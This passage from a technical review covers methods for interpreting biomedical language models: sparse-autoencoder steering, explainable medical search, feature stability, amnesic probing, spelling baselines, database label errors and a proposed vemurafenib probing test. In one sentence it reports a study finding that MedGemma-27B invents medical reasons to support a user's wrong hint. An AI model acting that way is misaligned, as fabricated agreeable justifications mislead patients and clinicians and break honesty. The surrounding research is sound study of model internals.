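where z̄_C and z̄_other are the average features of summaries inside and outside the chapter. They then added a multiple of v_C to the model's vectors. In a simulation of realistic use, this gave the Qwen models 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Other researchers have found that simpler methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the opposite for their task.

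The directions seem to persist after medical fine-tuning. A new dictionary trained on II-Medical-8B, a medical version of a Qwen model, gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.835 to those from the original dictionary. However, the formula for v_C amounts to subtracting one average reconstruction from another, so any two dictionaries that reconstruct the vectors accurately will give similar directions, even if their features differ.

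Some medical concepts may not fit into a few features. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how MedGemma-27B invents medical reasons to support a user's wrong hint, and found that this tendency is highly distributed.

### Explaining a medical search

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to medical search. Their models don't generate text but turn each question and passage into a single vector, and the search returns the passages closest to the question. BGE and Gemini Embedding are general models, while MedEmbed is BGE fine-tuned on clinical data. The autoencoder uses the TopK version of g, and its loss has a second part that draws each question's features towards those of its relevant passages:

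loss = reconstruction error + λ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss has the same form as the one that Meng and colleagues used to match the halves of sentences.

One test question is how kidney stones affect quality of life. The table shows the four features that best separate the top-ranked passage, which answers the question, from an irrelevant passage ranked sixth.

| Feature | Question | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage |
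|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0 |

Multiplying each passage's values by the question's and adding the results gives 0.59 for the relevant passage and 0.42 for the irrelevant one. Most of the difference comes from the "quality of life" feature, which is a sensible reason for the ranking. The "pandemic impact" feature also contributes, although the question doesn't mention a pandemic. It may respond to the effects of health problems more generally, in which case its label is too narrow.

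The search quality score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. On the clinical questions used for training and testing, BGE scored 53.1 before any further training and MedEmbed 52.5, so clinical fine-tuning did not improve the score there. Training a version of the autoencoder without sparsity raised the scores to 61.9 and 60.4. With only 128 or 256 active features, all three models kept at least 94% of their non-sparse version's score. Bouchacourt and Brison also tested the models on five other medical datasets, where the sparse versions lost less performance than the non-sparse ones, particularly on text unlike the training data.

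### Whether the same features appear twice

If features are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should find the same ones. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, tested this on FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter model. Its developers pretrained it on coded patient records rather than prose, so its tokens stand for events such as a high troponin level, a sign of heart damage.

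Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder from three random starting points and counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a counterpart. Only 21% of features recurred. They cite 30% for large language models and suggest that FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary explain the difference. They advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations, including an apparently meaningful one that responds to sedatives and opioids given to patients on ventilators.

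The features also lost useful information. When Sainsbury and colleagues used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in one hospital database, the features gave an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the model's original vectors and 0.864 for counts of the events in each record. In a second database the loss was small, with 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the original vectors.

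## Why these findings are hard to validate

Researchers can detect unstable features just by retraining the autoencoder, but other weaknesses are harder to detect. A probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use, or just the spelling of a name, and a correct answer can be counted as wrong when it is checked against a database.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

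Amnesic probing tests whether a model relies on a property that a probe can detect by removing the property from the vectors and checking whether the predictions get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and applied it to general-domain BERT.

They train a linear probe for a property, such as entity type, and find the direction w to which it responds. They then remove the part of each vector h that lies along w:

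h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the component of the vector h = (3, 4) along the probe's direction w = (1, 0) leaves h′ = (0, 4). Another probe may still detect the property from other directions, so researchers repeat the removal until a linear probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the altered vectors.

Removing any direction can damage a vector, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

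The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with the words left visible. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy, % | Most common label, % | Words correct after removal, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |

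Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information from BERT's final layer didn't harm its predictions. Removing entity type did more harm, even though the probe for it was only seven points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The entity types were categories such as people and organizations, so this result doesn't necessarily apply to drugs and genes. When the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict and removed phrase starts from the middle layers, predictions became slightly worse, so BERT may use this information before the final layer.

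Removing a property from a model's vectors to test whether the model uses it can also remove other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three amnesic probing experiments. The original method needed to remove 779 directions to eliminate grammatical relations, although BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing random directions as a control lowered it further, to 4.7%. The original method also failed this control for detailed parts of speech.

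Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results by removing one direction per class, defined as the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. With this method, accuracy was 79.5% after removing grammatical relations and 94.0% after random removal. They could not repeat the entity-type experiment because the data were unavailable.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate probes to check what such interventions change. They tried to alter whether BERT's vectors marked a subject as singular or plural. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original removal method scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving another property alone. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. Every English subject is singular or plural, so the checking probes had never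 been trained on a vector with neither, which may explain part of the gap in completeness. Still, the result favors replacing one drug's information with another's over erasing it.

If removing a property has no effect, the model may still use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the model could have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

Newer models show a similar gap between the information they contain and the information they use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a general model. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared the 100 features the probe weighted most with the 100 that the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to. Only 12 were in both groups. Switching off 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features that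 mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. But when they ranked the probe's features by activity as well as weight, switching off the top 16 changed 17.6% of answers. Some of the mismatch therefore came from ranking features by the probe's weights alone.

A model can also represent relations between general and specific concepts without those relations having much influence on its predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could often recover a concept's parent from the vectors of Qwen3 14B, but the directions the method identified only weakly controlled the model's word predictions.

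A large change in a layer during fine-tuning does not show that the layer matters. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examined four general-purpose models fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The researchers masked key words in the input, such as "tedious" in a film review, and measured how much the signal in each connection between components changed. They estimated the connection's importance by multiplying that change by the answer's sensitivity to the signal. The layers whose attention changed most during fine-tuning often did not contain the most important connections.

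The researchers then checked these estimates with activation patching. Corrupting the 400 highest-ranked connections lowered performance by 79 to 86%, while corrupting 400 random ones lowered it by 44 to 67%. The ranking is informative, but much of the effect isn't specific to the top-ranked connections, since corrupting random ones also did substantial damage. For BioBERT, the loss of clear entity-type clusters after fine-tuning therefore isn't evidence that the model lost something needed for its task. Freezing layers during training, as Touchent and de la Clergerie did, gives more direct evidence.

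### Clues in the spelling

Many biomedical names reveal their type. The ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin and "-tinib" a kind of cancer drug. V600E follows a standard code for variants and means that glutamic acid (E) replaces the amino acid valine (V) at position 600. Gene symbols are often short strings of capitals and digits. A program with a few rules could sort many of these names without any medical knowledge. BioBERT can use capitalization, but the standard PubMedBERT can't, because it converts all text to lower case.

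*Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe might also predict a word's category by recognizing the individual word. A fair test of entity types therefore needs names absent from the probe's training data and a baseline that uses only spelling, such as a classifier trained on every three-letter sequence in the names. If the baseline does as well as a probe on PubMedBERT, the probe's score is not evidence of knowledge beyond spelling.

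Results from older entity-recognition systems suggest that spelling is a strong clue. In *Comparing CNN and LSTM character-level embeddings in BiLSTM-CRF models* (2018), adding a list of known names improved chemical recognition by about 0.8% in a system without letter-based input but by only 0.3% in systems with it, apparently because the letters already supplied much of the same information.

An untrained model is another useful baseline. BERT with random weights still gives different tokens different vectors, so a probe can learn which tokens go with which type. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on pathology reports, a BERT with random weights reached most of the trained model's score. But random layers can also scramble information that a trained model would preserve, and a badly designed spelling classifier would make any language model appear to encode biomedical knowledge. Using both baselines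 is therefore best.

The spelling of a drug's name can also carry pharmacological information, because the ending often indicates how the drug works. *What's in a Name?* (2026) separates this information from knowledge of a particular drug by comparing real names with made-up ones that keep only the real ending or only the real stem. It found that the models' reliance on each part varied by task.

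The clearest biomedical evidence on unseen names comes from *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021). The paper divides the names in two test collections into three groups: names that also occur in the fine-tuning data, new synonyms for concepts in that data, and names of new concepts. The table gives the recall in percent for each group, in that order.

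| Model | NCBI, diseases | BC5CDR, diseases | BC5CDR, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names from the training data | 88.8 / 0 / 0 | 96.7 / 0 / 0 | 96.2 / 0 / 0 |
| BERT | 95.0 / 79.0 / 70.7 | 91.5 / 64.0 / 63.4 | 97.0 / 72.4 / 81.1 |
| BioBERT | 95.5 / 80.9 / 84.1 | 93.3 / 74.9 / 73.7 | 97.8 / 82.1 / 87.0 |
| PubMedBERT | 94.5 / 81.1 / 77.7 | 93.1 / 78.3 / 75.7 | 98.3 / 85.5 / 88.2 |

Between 62% and 65% of the test mentions also occur in the training data, and looking names up in a plain list finds most of them. BERT nearly matches the biomedical models on these names but trails by up to 14 points on names that are not in the training data. Biomedical pretraining therefore helps most with names that a model can't memorize from the labeled examples. These "new" names may still have occurred in PubMed, so the biomedical models could have learned the names themselves or just what disease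 names usually look like. Differences between the two biomedical models are less reliable. For example, BioBERT's lead of 6.4 points on new NCBI concepts amounts to about five of 81 mentions.

The term "COVID-19" was absent from both BioBERT's pretraining data and its fine-tuning data. BioBERT found 45.7% of the term's mentions in PubMed abstracts after fine-tuning on the NCBI data, but only 3.4% after fine-tuning on BC5CDR. When Kim and Kang changed "COVID-19" to "COVID" in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8% with NCBI fine-tuning and 55.1% with BC5CDR. The context was identical, so the unusual spelling must have caused many of the misses.

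Changing a single example in the NCBI fine-tuning data, so that the disease name "EA-2" became "EA", cut recall on COVID-19 from 45.7% to 11.2%. In BC5CDR, names of this form, such as "MK-486", are chemicals, so a model trained on that dataset may have learned that COVID-19 was not a disease. These experiments show what the fine-tuned models rely on, but the frozen vectors may contain more information.

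### What a controlled comparison needs

Even when a model does better on unseen names, we can't tell which part of biomedical pretraining caused the gain. PubMedBERT differs from BERT in its training text, vocabulary, handling of capital letters and starting weights, and even BioBERT has had more training than BERT. The version of BlueBERT that Kim and Kang tested is also about three times the size of the other models in their comparison.

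To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain two models with the same design, vocabulary, starting weights and number of steps, one on PubMed and the other on Wikipedia and books. Two more models with the other vocabulary would show whether vocabulary and text have separate effects. Researchers should also repeat the pretraining of all four models with several sets of random starting weights. Averaging several fine-tuning runs, as Gu and colleagues did, isn't a substitute, because all those runs begin with the same pretrained weights.

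With five starting points, this design requires 20 pretraining runs. Researchers could test BioBERT's training method with less compute by continuing to train BERT on general text for the same number of steps. If BioBERT still had clearer gene clusters than this model, additional training alone could not explain the difference.

Researchers cannot make every training condition equal when they compare models with different vocabularies. A PubMed vocabulary splits medical words into fewer tokens than a general vocabulary does, so a model that uses it covers more PubMed text in the same number of tokens. Matching the amount of text would instead give the models different numbers of training steps. Researchers have to choose whether to match tokens or text, or do the comparison both ways.

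### Errors and gaps in the databases

Databases supply the correct answers for most tests of biomedical knowledge, but a relation missing from a database isn't necessarily false. This matters for tests like Wysocki and colleagues', where "false" pairs are random combinations that CIViC doesn't list. Suppose a fraction q of the false pairs are really true, and the model scores them like other true pairs. Then

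measured AUC = (1 − q) × real AUC + q × 0.5

If a tenth of the pairs labeled false are actually true, a perfect model scores an AUC of 0.95, and a model with a real AUC of 0.80 scores 0.77. Correcting for these missing facts barely raises a score near chance. BioBERT scored 0.544 on balanced drug–gene pairs, and its real AUC would be only 0.555 even if a fifth of the pairs labeled false were true. These calculations cover only errors in the test data, but errors in the fine-tuning data could also have made the model itself worse.

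Missing entries are a bigger problem when a model answers freely. In Meng and colleagues' review, most of the answers that the cell biologist accepted were missing from UMLS. Names can be missing as well as relations, and *Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Dictionary-based Synonym Generalization* (2023) treats unlisted synonyms as a central weakness of dictionary-based systems for recognizing names.

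Databases and test collections can also follow different rules. Kim and Kang found that their databases list "seizures" and "generalized seizures" under the same concept, but the annotators of BC5CDR marked only "seizures". A system that returned the longer name was therefore scored as wrong.

Expert review can correct some of these errors. The experts should check a random sample of both correct and incorrect answers without knowing which model produced them, because reviewing only a favored model's mistakes would raise its score unfairly. They also need a "not known" option, because researchers may never have tested whether a drug acts on a given protein. Laboratory screens that test one drug against hundreds of proteins provide better negative examples than randomly pairing drugs with proteins. Expert judgments still vary, as disagreements between CIViC and OncoKB over drug resistance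 show.

Even a perfect database could overlap with the training text. CIViC summarizes published papers, and many of their abstracts are in PubMed. This overlap is a problem when a study tests whether a model can infer a new fact, but not when it tests whether the model has stored a published one. Shaier and colleagues reduced the overlap by using abstracts that appeared after the models' training. An older paper may still have stated the same fact, so researchers would also have to check when each fact was first published. Studies should also name the database release they used.

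### The interpretability illusion

A finding can also depend on which text the researcher chose. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaning in individual neurons, here the single numbers in the start marker's final 768-number vector. For each neuron, they examined the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of songs when the text was questions from Quora, and to historical events or opening dates when it was one set of Wikipedia passages. In novels, the neuron's top sentences described people handling documents and other objects.

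Two annotators examined sets of the sentences that most strongly activated 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 patterns across four collections of sentences. A clear pattern in a direction's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction has one meaning.

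Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so that topic differs from one collection to the next. Annotators may add to the illusion by seeing patterns that aren't there.

Some directions did behave consistently. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a pattern in which the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value increased. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce. The words most often involved were common ones, such as "can" and "is".

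The experiment used general BERT, but biomedical studies face the same risk. A direction that seems to mean "drug" in PubMed abstracts could actually be responding to descriptions of experiments, and in hospital notes it could respond to lists of doses. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Two samples of PubMed would be too similar, so a biomedical study should include different kinds of text, such as abstracts, hospital notes and patient forums. It should also examine sentences with medium and low values, because the top ten sentences can't show whether a direction follows a concept throughout its range. If the pattern disappears in one collection, the researcher should check whether the concept occurs there often enough to test.

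### A test for vemurafenib

Vemurafenib treats melanoma by blocking the BRAF protein when it has a mutation such as V600E. A test of whether a model represents what the drug blocks should compare it with trametinib, which treats the same BRAF-mutated melanoma but blocks a different protein, MEK. A model that merely associates vemurafenib with cancer, melanoma or BRAF could confuse the two drugs.

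The suffix "-rafenib" marks drugs that block RAF proteins, the family that includes BRAF, so a model could infer a drug's target from its name. The test should therefore include vemurafenib's early code name, PLX4032, which contains no clue to the drug's target, and an invented name such as "pelvorafenib". A pharmacologist should also check the drugs' targets against laboratory results. Sorafenib blocks RAF proteins along with many others, so it would be a poor example of either a BRAF inhibitor or a drug with another target.

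The researcher then inserts each drug name into the same sentences, such as "Patients received ____ twice daily", taken from abstracts, trial descriptions and hospital notes. None of the sentences should mention a gene or a disease. If d is the average of the name's token vectors at some layer of frozen PubMedBERT, and g is a protein's vector obtained in the same way, a probe can score how well they match:

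s(d, g) = dᵀWg

Training sets the matrix W using hundreds of other drugs and their targets, with every drug that acts on RAF or MEK left out. The probe therefore can't memorize the answer for vemurafenib. If BRAF gets high scores with every drug, that shouldn't count as knowledge either, so the useful measure is

D = [s(vemurafenib, BRAF) − s(vemurafenib, MEK)] − [s(trametinib, BRAF) − s(trametinib, MEK)]

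Suppose vemurafenib scores 2.0 with BRAF and 1.2 with MEK, and trametinib scores 1.8 with BRAF and 1.5 with MEK. Vemurafenib scores 0.8 higher with BRAF than with MEK, and trametinib scores 0.3 higher, so D, the difference between these two gaps, is 0.5. If the model had learned only that both drugs go with BRAF-mutated melanoma, D would be close to 0. The researcher should repeat the test with a spelling-only classifier, with random model weights, and with random labels to measure selectivity.

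To test use, the researcher gives PubMedBERT the prompt "vemurafenib inhibits ____" and compares the probabilities of BRAF and MEK. The next step is to replace only the part of vemurafenib's vector that the probe uses to identify targets:

h′ = h_vemurafenib + P(h_trametinib − h_vemurafenib)

P keeps the few directions in the drug's vector that W responds to most strongly and sets the rest to zero. If PubMedBERT uses this information, the change should make MEK more probable relative to BRAF. Replacing the same number of random directions should have much less effect. Melanoma should remain a likely answer to "vemurafenib treats ____", because both drugs treat it.

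One drug could give the right result by luck, so the researcher should fix the analysis in advance and repeat it with several dozen pairs of drugs that treat the same disease through different targets. The result would apply to the released PubMedBERT. Attributing it to biomedical text would also require the controlled pair of models, pretrained on different text but otherwise alike. For vemurafenib itself, the possible results would support different conclusions:

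| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe separates vemurafenib from antibiotics but not from trametinib | The vector identifies a cancer drug, or one linked to melanoma |
| The probe matches vemurafenib and "pelvorafenib" with BRAF, but not PLX4032 | The probe relies on the ending, or the code name is too rare in PubMed |
| The probe matches both vemurafenib and PLX4032 with BRAF, but replacing the target information has no effect | The vector contains the target, but the model doesn't use it here or has another copy |
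| The probe matches both names with BRAF, and the replacement shifts the answer towards MEK but leaves melanoma unchanged | PubMedBERT represents vemurafenib as a BRAF inhibitor and uses that information |
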